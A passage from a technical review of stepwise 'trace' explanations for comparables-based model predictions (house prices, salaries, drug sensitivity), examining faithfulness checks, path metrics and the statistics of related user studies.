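| Crop yield | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.25 |

The energy and crop traces could be exact. The house and drug traces can't be.

Dividing a gap by the total size of the adjustments, ignoring their signs, gives a more stable measure of its severity than dividing it by the model's difference. The model's difference is zero for the crop trace, so it can't be used as a divisor there. For the practice house, it gives a gap of 480%, mainly because the model prices the two houses almost equally. Measured against the total size of the adjustments, the gap is 17% for the first tutorial comparable, 52% for the second, 47% for the practice house and 36% for the drug.

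We calculated this from nine illustrations, so we can't use it to estimate the method's average error. The tutorial screen needs extra caution because its adjustments match, to the last digit, those on the tutorial screen for linear adjustments, which should come from a different calculation. So at least one of the two screens doesn't show the output of the method it illustrates. As far as we can tell, the practice and main-session screens don't have this problem, but they supply only three traces.

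### Checking the stops

Errors that cancel don't show up in the total. In an invented model that prices a house at 40 × area × grade, the price rises from 400 to 840 when area goes from 2 to 3 and grade from 5 to 7. Suppose an explanation changes area first and lists +300 for area and +140 for grade. These add up to the correct total, 440. But the model's price for a house with an area of 3 and a grade of 5 is 600, so the true adjustments are +200 and +240.

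To catch this we have to run the model at every stop. The error at stop *t* is

*e*ₜ = (*v*ₜ − *v*₀) − [*f*(*x*ₜ) − *f*(*x*₀)].

Subtracting the starting values keeps the comparable's residual out of the calculation. The error at the last stop, *e*ₙ, is the gap from the first check. The error in a single adjustment is *e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁. In the example, the errors at the two stops are 100 and 0, so the area adjustment is 100 too high and the grade adjustment is 100 too low. The largest absolute error over all stops is probably the most useful single number to report.

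A three-step trace has two intermediate stops, so comparing the adjusted price with the model's prediction at each one takes only two more runs. Readers can't make this comparison from the published screens, which show the adjusted price at each intermediate stop but leave the model's prediction blank. When a step changes a number rather than a category, one more run at its midpoint gives a rough idea of whether the predicted price changes steadily across the step.

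### The modelling study

Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on whole data sets. They trained one model for each of five tasks, using 80% of the data:

| Task | Data | Attributes | Model's average error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price | Sales in King County, US | 6 | $107,800 | 78% |
| Salary | Stack Overflow survey of software developers | 6 | $22,000 | 68% |
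| Energy use | ASHRAE data on buildings | 5 | 0.22 kWh | 95% |
| Drug sensitivity | Cancer cell lines | 7 | 75.3 µM | 82% |
| Crop yield | Indian states | 7 | 157,000 tons | 98% |

These averages suggest that the screens show cases the models predict unusually well. For the comparable on each screen, the drug model's prediction differs from the known outcome by 4.6 µM, and the crop model's by about 100 tonnes. However, a few very large values may be inflating the averages.

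The study scored each method's final estimate for the subject in three ways:

- **Prediction error** is the absolute gap between the estimate and the true outcome.
- **Unfaithfulness** is the absolute gap between the estimate and the model's prediction.
- **Uncertainty bounds** are the range from the lowest to the highest value among the comparables, after adjustment if the method adjusts them.

On house prices, stepwise traces did best on error, unfaithfulness and range. Linear adjustments came next, and regression across the comparables did about as poorly as plain averaging. Using eight comparables instead of one reduced error and unfaithfulness for every method but widened the range. Using more distant comparables made all three measures worse.

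Zhang and colleagues report similar trends for the other four tasks, with some differences in the effect of distance. On energy use, the traces stayed stable as the comparables got further away and the other methods got worse, as we would hope for a method meant for distant comparables. On drug sensitivity, distance made little difference to error or unfaithfulness for any method, perhaps because the selected cell lines were all similar enough. The study presents its results as smoothed curves, not a table, so it is much easier to see how the methods rank than how far the best one leads.

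The range of the adjusted values is a poor measure of uncertainty when the number of comparables varies. Adding a comparable can never narrow the range, and the range is zero with only one comparable, when the estimate is least secure. If the adjusted values are independent and normally distributed, the expected range is 1.13 standard deviations for two comparables, 2.06 for four and 2.85 for eight. But the standard deviation of the average of eight values is only about a third of that of a single value. Comparing methods at the same number of comparables avoids this problem.

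What a perfect score would be depends on a detail that the paper leaves open. On the screens, each trace starts from the comparable's known outcome. The combined estimate is then

*f*(subject) + average residual + average fitting error,

with both averages weighted by similarity. An exact trace from one house would be unfaithful by that house's whole residual, which would be around $100,000 if the model errs on comparables as much as it does on average. But the paper's formulas for adjusted values use the fitted function's own value at the subject, and the known outcome doesn't appear in them. On that version, an exact trace has no unfaithfulness, no range, and the same prediction error as the model. The description of the study doesn't specify which version it used, so we can't tell how close the traces came to the best possible result.

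The same formula helps explain why closer comparables would improve accuracy even when the traces are exact and start from known outcomes. The estimate's error is the comparables' average residual minus the subject's own residual. Similar houses are more likely to share whatever the model leaves out, so more of the error cancels.

### Why the final estimate is not enough

All three scores in the modelling study depend only on values at the end of the trace, which is a serious limitation for a method meant to explain a prediction through its steps. For example, a trace could start from the model's prediction for the comparable, change every attribute in a single step, and add the difference between the model's predictions for the two houses. This trace would end exactly at the prediction for the subject, so it would be perfectly faithful by this measure, as would a table that credits the entire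 difference to bathrooms.

The comparison with linear adjustments has a related weakness. LIME uses the model's outputs only around the comparable, whereas the fitting procedure for a trace uses them all the way to the subject. The trace therefore has more information about the output on which the study scores it. A one-step line through the model's predictions at both ends would be a better baseline. It needs two runs of the model, and no trace could be more faithful at the subject. Any advantage of the traces would then have to be in the individual adjustments.

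The sensitivity analysis of the penalty weights defines unfaithfulness in the same way, so it measures how much faithfulness is lost to readability only in the final estimate, not in the values at the stops.

### Measures of the route

The standard scores for counterfactual explanations don't help us choose between routes either. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, uses four, which measure whether the counterfactual reaches the target prediction, how far it is from the original, what fraction of the features changed, and how well it fits the distribution of the data. With a fixed comparable and a fixed subject, all four are the same for every route.

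Some of them become useful again when we apply them to the stops. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* suggests this for plausibility and robustness, among other properties, and notes that researchers often overlook it. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a simple measure of plausibility, the average distance from an input to its *q* nearest data points. Unlike the log-likelihood in *CEL*, this measure doesn't require a trained density model.

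We can illustrate these measures with the invented houses from the discussion of realistic paths. The comparable has 900 square feet and one bathroom, and the model prices it at $300,000. The subject has 2,700 square feet and three bathrooms, and the model prices it at $520,000. We also suppose that the model prices a one-bathroom house of 2,700 square feet at $480,000. The whole data set consists of the comparable, the subject, P, Q and R, and we set *q* to 2. We measure distances in standard deviations and prices in thousands of dollars. All the adjustments are exact.

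| | Bathrooms first | Area first | Alternating | Through P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustments | −50, +270 | +180, +40 | +90, +20, +90, +20 | +15, +170, +35 |
| Number of steps | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most attributes changed in one step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Length, straight-line steps | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.02 |
| Length, attribute by attribute | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 6.90 |
| Distance to data at the worst stop | 1.84 | 1.41 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
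| Price reversals | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of adjustments | 160 | 70 | 35 | 69 |

The two ways of measuring length give different results for the route through P and Q. Hamer and colleagues add up the straight-line distances of the steps, because a shorter path means less work for the person following it. By that measure the route through P and Q is the shortest, because it changes several attributes at once. Adding up the changes in each attribute separately gives a better measure for a trace. Under this measure, any excess over the 4.50 between the comparable and the subject is backtracking, and here the extra 2.40 comes entirely from moving away from downtown and back.

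A path can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends, so we can use this limit to check published figures. In Hamer and colleagues' results for logistic regression on the Give Me Some Credit data, FACE's paths average 2.72 in length, but their ends are 2.97 apart on average. C-CHVAE moves in a single step, so its two figures should be identical, but with a random forest on census data they are 2.69 and 2.59. The lengths and distances probably come from separate runs, so differences of a few per cent between them are too small to interpret. This includes the 2% by which StEP's paths on Credit Card Default exceed a straight line.

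**Distance to data.** We score a path by the stop farthest from the data instead of the average over stops, because one unrealistic house can produce a misleading adjustment, and averaging it with ordinary stops would make the path look better than it is. Valero-Leal and colleagues use a total along the whole path, including the inputs between stops. That is more thorough, but the extra coverage matters only if the explanation leads readers to draw conclusions about those inputs.

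**Reversals.** The number of reversals is hard to interpret without knowing how many are unavoidable. In the table, both attributes normally raise the price, so any reversal is avoidable, and the one on the bathrooms-first route is a useful warning. That reversal comes from the model's odd price for a tiny house with three bathrooms, which is also the point farthest from the data.

**Unevenness.** The standard deviation is easier to read than the variance Zhang and colleagues use, because it is in dollars. We would give unevenness the least weight of the measures, since a model may really add $180,000 for one attribute and $40,000 for another.

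As with the optimiser's penalties, a single jump from the comparable to the subject would score well on nearly every row. It would score badly only on the number of attributes changed in one step, so any comparison of paths should include that measure.

Limits are easier to interpret here than a weighted score, as with the tolerance for gaps between stops. Suppose each step may change only one attribute. If the worst stop may be up to 1.5 from the data, the area-first route is best, with two steps. If the limit is 1.2, the alternating route is best, with four. Whoever chooses the limit must explicitly decide how much added realism justifies two more steps.

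### Opportunity potential

A different kind of measure compares a path with the other paths someone might have taken. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2025) developed one for recourse in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*. They worry that someone who starts on a plan may have to abandon it halfway. For instance, a person who takes a full-time job to qualify for a loan may no longer be able to qualify through further education. They therefore prefer paths whose early steps are useful for several outcomes.

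Their measure, *opportunity potential*, is the share of the path to one counterfactual *a* that also brings the person closer to another counterfactual *b*. If *z*ₐ and *z*_b are the straight lines from the person to each of them, it is

*l*ₐ,b = (*z*ₐ · *z*_b) / (*z*ₐ · *z*ₐ),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The formula finds the point on the way to *a* that is closest to *b*.

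For example, suppose an applicant can get a loan either by adding 4 units of savings (*a*) or by adding 3 units of savings and 4 of income (*b*). The lines are (4, 0) and (3, 4), so

*l*ₐ,b = (4 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (4² + 0²) = 12/16 = 0.75.

The first three units of savings help with both plans, and the fourth helps only with *a*. In the other direction the result is 12/25 = 0.48, so the measure is not symmetric.

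The paper puts a minus sign in front of this formula. With the lines defined as above, the sign must be a mistake, because two paths in exactly the same direction would score 0. The minus sign is correct in the appendix, where the derivation uses a vector that points from *b* back to the person.

Sokol and colleagues implemented the idea in a package called FACELIFT, which builds on FACE's graph of real examples. On a graph, the program follows the shortest path to *a* and recalculates the shortest distance to *b* at every vertex, stopping when that distance no longer falls. Suppose the path to *a* has edges of length 1, 1 and 2, and the distance to *b* goes from 5 to 4 to 3.5, then rises to 4.2. Only the first two edges count, so the opportunity potential is their combined length divided by the length of the whole path, or 2/4 = 0.5.

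FACELIFT finds the *c* closest counterfactuals and recommends the one with the highest opportunity potential. Sokol and colleagues tested it on three tabular data sets, with a small neural network as the model. These are the averages for *c* = 5:

| | FACE: distance | FACE: opportunity potential | FACELIFT: distance | FACELIFT: opportunity potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2.16 | 0.31 | 2.40 | 0.61 |
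| Adult Income | 3.59 | 0.30 | 3.71 | 0.82 |
| Credit Default | 1.10 | 0.21 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

On German Credit, where the evaluation covered 257 people with a bad predicted rating, FACELIFT roughly doubled the opportunity potential for an 11% increase in distance. The extra distance looks larger in comparison with methods that don't have to follow real examples. One of these, Prototype, had an average distance of 1.14 and an opportunity potential of 0.32. Raising *c* to 10 increased FACELIFT's opportunity potential on German Credit to 0.65 and its distance to 2.54. As *c* grows, the gains in opportunity potential shrink quickly while the distance keeps rising, so Sokol and colleagues recommend a small *c*.

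We would expect FACELIFT to score best on opportunity potential, since it selects for that measure, so the more informative result is how little extra distance it needed. The comparison of opportunity potential also may not be quite fair. For the other methods, the alternatives used to calculate it had to be at least one unit apart. For FACELIFT on the tabular data, they appear to be the lower-ranked candidates. Candidates that lie close together would raise the score, because a path towards one of them also leads towards the rest.

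### When the destination is fixed

Opportunity potential can't help us choose between routes from one comparable to one subject, because the formula always gives 1 when *a* and *b* are the same point. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish between different routes to the same counterfactual. We also don't need it here, because a trace is not a plan that someone might abandon halfway. For the same reason, we don't need Hamer and colleagues' test of how well StEP works when people deviate from its instructions.

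The formula could still help in choosing comparables if we start each line from the subject instead. Suppose the subject has 2,000 square feet and the comparables have 2,400, 2,800 and 1,700. The line to the 2,400-square-foot house scores 1 against the line to the 2,800-square-foot house and 0 against the line to the 1,700-square-foot house. A score of 0 here means that the two comparables lie on opposite sides of the subject, so an error in the floor-area rate would partly cancel. Two comparables that score highly against each other would share the error.

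Sokol and colleagues compare paths that share both ends using *direction difference*. It divides each path into the same number of equal lengths, measures the distance between the paths at each dividing point, and adds up the distances, with optional weights. Suppose the comparable and the subject are one standard deviation apart in both area and grade, and we divide each path into two. Halfway along, the area-first path has reached (1, 0), the grade-first path (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.5, 0.5). All three meet at the end, so the unweighted difference is 1.41 between the area-first and grade-first paths, and 0.71 between either of them and the diagonal. More dividing points give larger totals, so totals are comparable only if they use the same number of points.

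Direction difference measures how much two routes differ, but it doesn't show which is better. It is most informative when read alongside the adjustments. If two very different routes give each attribute nearly the same adjustment, the explanation hardly depends on which route is chosen.

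## What studies with users found

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations in three studies: think-aloud sessions with 25 students, an online experiment with 330 people, and interviews with five property professionals. In the experiment, people estimated house prices and salaries more accurately with stepwise traces than with the other types of explanation, but it is much less clear that the steps were the reason.

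### The think-aloud sessions

The 25 students came from one university and had an average age of 23. Two had a background in real estate and one had valuation experience. In an hour-long session, each student estimated house prices, salaries or the energy use of buildings with two or three of the four types of explanation: plain comparables, comparables with a regression, comparables with linear adjustments, and comparables with traces.

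With plain comparables, some students relied on the closest one or two and ignored the rest. One student noticed that the model had underpredicted the price of every comparable, so they guessed above its prediction for the subject. This is a sensible use of the residuals and needs no adjustments. Another student found it hard to learn anything from the errors when the model overpredicted some prices and underpredicted others.

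The regression appealed mainly to people with technical backgrounds. One student objected that it weighted education heavily for somebody with 25 years of work experience. Students who knew real estate found the linear adjustments familiar, but another student wondered how the tool had calculated them.

Students had mixed reactions to the traces. One liked having "fewer things to look at each step". Another had distrusted a linear adjustment that changed the floor area of a 3,000-square-foot house by 1,500 square feet, and saw no such jumps in the traces. But three students called the display overwhelming, and students typically kept the steps hidden. One student became convinced by the adjusted prices after a few practice cases and then felt too lazy to look at the expanded table. A user who stops checking the steps would miss an error in a later trace.

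### The online experiment

For the main study, Zhang and colleagues recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website for research participants. They assigned each person to one type of explanation and to either house prices or salaries. They left out energy use because people in a pilot study had struggled to understand it. Everyone saw cases with one, two, three and four comparables.

For each case, participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the actual value. The researchers treated the midpoint of the range as the participant's estimate. They counted a result as significant only if *p* was at most .005, because they made several comparisons.

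| Measure | Traces against the other types | Effect of more comparables |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the midpoint | Lower (*p* < .0001) | Falls from one to two (*p* < .0001), rises from three to four (*p* = .0014) |
| Width of the 90% range | Narrower (*p* = .0008) | Narrows from one to two (*p* < .003), then no clear change |
| Correctness density | Higher (*p* < .0001) | Rises from one to two (*p* < .0001), then no clear change |

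Zhang and colleagues had also expected linear adjustments, which are the ordinary appraiser's grid with rates taken from the model, to do better than plain comparables and regression. They found no significant difference among the three on any measure, although the estimates from linear adjustments had come second in the modelling study.

The size of the benefit from traces is hard to judge because the text gives test statistics and *p*-values but no average errors in dollars. Readers would have to estimate the effect from a chart of log-transformed errors. The published screen shows 20 cases per person, which would make about 6,600 responses. With that many, even a fairly small difference can produce a very low *p*-value.

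Users' error rose from three to four comparables, even though the tool's own estimates became more accurate with more comparables in the modelling study. This suggests that people found four comparables harder to use, perhaps because there was too much to read. A trace adds the most numbers to the screen, so we would expect error to rise most among people using traces, but the published analysis doesn't test whether the effect of a fourth comparable depends on the type of explanation.

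Participants mostly rated all the explanations as helpful and fairly easy to use, with no significant differences. A summary table in the paper lists traces as making the comparables more helpful, but the *p*-value for that effect is .041, which doesn't meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. The columns showing the individual steps received somewhat lower ratings than the other parts of the screen, but this difference wasn't significant either.

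### Scoring accuracy and confidence together

The third measure in the table, *correctness probability density*, combines the accuracy of a person's estimate with the width of their range. It treats the person's belief as a normal distribution centred on the midpoint *m*. A 90% range spans 3.29 standard deviations of a normal distribution, so

*σ* = (highest value − lowest value) / 3.29.

The score is the height of that bell curve at the actual value *y*:

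density = 1/(*σ*√(2π)) × exp(−(*y* − *m*)² / (2*σ*²)).

Suppose a house actually sold for $500,000, and four people give these ranges, in thousands of dollars:

| Range | Midpoint | *σ* | Density per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 700 | 500 | 121.6 | 0.0033 |
| 440 to 540 | 490 | 30.4 | 0.0124 |
| 480 to 520 | 500 | 12.2 | 0.0328 |
| 540 to 580 | 560 | 12.2 | 0.0000002 |

The first person is exactly right on average but so unsure that the score is low. The second is slightly off but scores almost four times as high. The fourth is as confident as the third but wrong, and scores almost nothing.

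This looks reasonable for a single house, but averaging the scores over many houses rewards overconfidence. A confident miss can only bring a score down to zero, while a confident hit can raise it without limit. If a person's honest uncertainty has standard deviation *s* and they report *σ* instead, their expected score is

1/√(2π(*s*² + *σ*²)),

which keeps rising as *σ* shrinks. Somebody whose honest 90% range is $100,000 wide would raise their expected score by almost 40% by reporting a range of $20,000. Averaging the logarithm of the density would remove this incentive, because the honest range then has the highest expected score.

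The bonus scheme also encouraged narrow ranges. Participants earned £0.10 each time their range contained the actual value and extended no more than about 10% either side of it, or $50,000 either side for a $500,000 house. The house-price model's errors average $107,800. If they were normally distributed, a range would have to extend about $222,000 either side of the model's prediction to contain the actual price 90% of the time. Even if the errors were half as large for the houses in the study, such a range would usually have been too wide to earn the bonus. The median participant earned £0.60, for six successful cases.

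The incentive makes the width of a range a poor measure of how sure someone felt, but it doesn't explain why the trace group gave narrower ranges, since all four groups had the same incentive. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the 90% ranges contained the actual value, which would be the most useful check. The lower error of the midpoints is better evidence for traces than either of the other two measures, because nobody can improve it just by sounding more confident.

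Traces may also make people too confident. The spread of the comparables' values on the screen predicted the width of people's ranges much better than the type of explanation did. In one case from the main session, the first two comparables sold for $519,000 and $430,000, and their adjusted prices were $363,600 and $358,200. Both adjustments came from the same model, and any error they shared would leave the $5,400 gap unchanged, even though such a small gap looks very precise. A student in the think-aloud sessions said that small differences like this made him more confident.

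The statistical analysis adjusts for this spread. Narrowing the spread is one of the main things traces do, so the adjustment probably removes part of their effect on people's ranges. The *p*-value of .0008 is for the effect that remains after the adjustment.

### Whether the steps made the difference

Participants had to estimate what a house sold for or what a person earned, not what the model would predict. Suppose the model prices a house at $450,000 and it sold for $550,000. A participant who understood the model perfectly and repeated its price would be off by $100,000, while one who knew nothing about the model but guessed $500,000 would be off by only $50,000. So a low error shows that the tool helped people value houses, but not that they understood how the model values them.

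Participants could also do well without reading the explanation. Every version of the screen showed the model's prediction for the subject and a combined estimate based on the comparables ($376,800 and $358,600 in the main-session example). The combined estimate differed between the four groups, and the modelling study suggests that the trace group's was the most accurate. Participants who copied it would therefore have had the lowest error in the trace group. One student in the think-aloud sessions did nearly this with linear adjustments, checking only that each adjustment went in a sensible direction before following the combined estimate.

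But copying can't fully explain the results. If everyone had copied the combined estimate, we would expect the group with linear adjustments to come second, as it did in the modelling study, but it didn't. The difference may have been too small to detect, or people may have given more weight to the model's prediction. There is good evidence that people defer to such tools. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 survey, describes an experiment with over 1,500 participants in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, even when it was wrong.

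The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the steps. Compared with the linear group, the trace group had different adjustments, a button that revealed the steps, and extra training on how to read them. If a fifth group had seen the trace's adjustments and totals without the button and done just as well, the benefit would have come from better numbers. That explanation seems quite likely, because the students rarely wanted to see the steps once they trusted the totals.

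### Asking people to predict the model

A more direct test of understanding is to hide the model's prediction and have people work it out. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which shares an author (Lim) with *Comparables XAI*, tested 340 people this way. The researchers trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six attributes. As an explanation, participants saw a list of weights, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two. In the first 40 trials they predicted the model's answer, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. In the next 40 they tried to change the model's answer by altering one attribute.

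The best format depended on the data. With the explanation visible, people correctly predicted the mushroom model's answer 78.7% of the time using the tree and 65.6% using the weights. For wine, people predicting from memory were right 72.3% of the time if they had learned from the weights and 63.9% if they had learned from the tree. Changing the model's answer was harder. On wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with the weights and 26.8% with the tree. The participants were a selected group, because another 300 people had failed a comprehension check.

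The second task tests something close to what people are meant to learn from a trace, which is how the output changes when one attribute changes. In a similar experiment on traces, people could study several traced houses, then estimate the model's price for a new house, or how much the model would add for another bathroom. The new house would be shown without a trace or prediction, so they couldn't copy the answer.

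Such an experiment could also test whether extra faithfulness helps readers. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied faithfulness directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people wavy line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a dip, and a coloured overlay was meant to mark that stretch. For some participants, the researchers shifted the overlay so that it covered only part of the stretch. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

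| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, and reducing the overlap to 55% made little further difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. We can't convert overlap on a chart into a dollar error in a trace, but the pattern suggests that large errors matter a lot and that removing the last small ones may not help most readers.

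Baer and colleagues also found that people's ratings of an explanation matched their accuracy at prediction only when the explanation was fully correct. This is a reason not to rely on comments such as one student's that trace adjustments make "a lot more sense". Even with a perfect overlay, only about a quarter of participants could name the right pattern, so a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee understanding.

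### What property professionals wanted

The five professionals had three to seven years of valuation experience. Zhang and colleagues showed them several versions of the explanation, including traces that each left out one of the four readability criteria.

Participants particularly valued steps with few changes, because less information makes houses easier to compare. One said that changing one attribute per step and never returning to it matched their real workflow. Another was happy for an attribute to change several times if this showed a nonlinear effect in more detail.

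The professionals accepted reversals in price as normal, because real adjustments go both up and down. This is another reason to drop the penalty on reversals. But they worried about very large adjustments, which one of them took as a sign that the comparable wasn't similar enough to the subject. Spreading a large adjustment over several even steps, as the evenness criterion encourages, could hide this warning.

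Users disagreed about the hypothetical houses in the middle of a trace. One considered them unreliable because they have no market prices, and thought that basing the next adjustment on them might add uncertainty. Another, who often struggles to find enough comparables, welcomed them as additional references. The first user is right about valuation, because a hypothetical house's price comes from the model and adds no evidence about the market. Treating it as another comparable would count the model's estimate twice. But the lack of a market price doesn't matter when the goal is to explain the model. The screen should make clear that these houses are invented.

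### Length and mental effort

The professionals' preference for few changes has some experimental support. In a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 people, described in the same 2025 survey, longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. Explanations that repeated variables or introduced more new concepts had the same effects. The result for repetition supports changing each attribute only once, at least when the model has no important bends.

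The effect on accuracy is less consistent. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no significant differences between explanations with three weights and ones with six, or between trees with two levels and ones with three. *CoAX* (2026), which simulates how people reason with explanations, found no consistent trend in accuracy with the number of attributes its simulated users attended to. But *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate with explanations of at most eight concepts.

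These results are compatible if users start to have difficulty only at some length beyond six items. A single trace through six attributes would then be manageable. Four traces side by side contain up to 24 adjustments, which may partly explain why a fourth comparable didn't help.

People's ratings of counterfactual explanations also don't clearly show whether fewer changes are better. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all three data sets, the number of changed attributes had almost no correlation with overall quality. For mushrooms alone, counterfactuals with more changes tended to get lower ratings, which the researchers interpret as a preference for fewer changes.

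That interpretation depends on how they coded the answers. Their scale runs from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", so a low number is a good rating. The paper doesn't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, people preferred mushroom explanations with more changes. The heart-disease data showed no significant relationship either way.

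Other research on preferences is mostly about recourse. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), a study with about 200 respondents, the best predictors of satisfaction were trust and whether people thought they could make the change. Feasibility should matter much less for a house-price trace. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports that standard measures, such as closeness to the original case, often don't match what users prefer.

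Another concern in studies of written AI explanations is whether readers notice mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people 15 reasoning problems, each with an AI-written answer and explanation of 42 to 150 words. Seven of the answers contained planted errors. According to their statistical model, people correctly judged wrong answers 54% of the time when the explanation was of medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. Length made less difference when the answer was right.

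The evidence that medium-length explanations best help readers find mistakes is weak. Each problem had an explanation of only one length, and the seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, an average of two or three per length. The errors in the medium-length explanations may just have been easier to spot. The effect is still plausible, since a very short explanation gives readers little to check and a long one makes a mistake harder to find.

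Longer conversations and more information also increased mental load in an experiment by Wu and colleagues, cited in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026). *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students showed less understanding after longer replies from an AI tutor, but more after replies that elaborated on a point concretely. The researchers didn't control the length of the replies, so confused students may have prompted longer ones. Still, the result suggests that the content of the extra words matters as well as their number. An intermediate house is a concrete detail, but a column that mostly repeats the previous one only adds length.

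Explanations don't necessarily increase overall mental effort. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with a system that searches for good settings by trial and error. They rated their workload on a standard questionnaire, first without explanations and then with them. Among those who received rules, one of three explanation formats, average mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100 and frustration from 49.5 to 40.4. The formats didn't differ significantly. Practice could account for some of the improvement, because the phase with explanations came second. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which studied breast cancer care, found that concise, visually clear explanations limited to relevant information were the most promising.

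None of the three studies of traces reports measuring mental load, although small steps are used partly to reduce it. Readers who keep the steps hidden will miss any suspicious ones. The program could open a trace automatically when one adjustment is unusually large for the change in the attribute, or when the fitted price at a stop is far from the model's own output. Readers would then see the extra columns only when there was a particular reason to check them.
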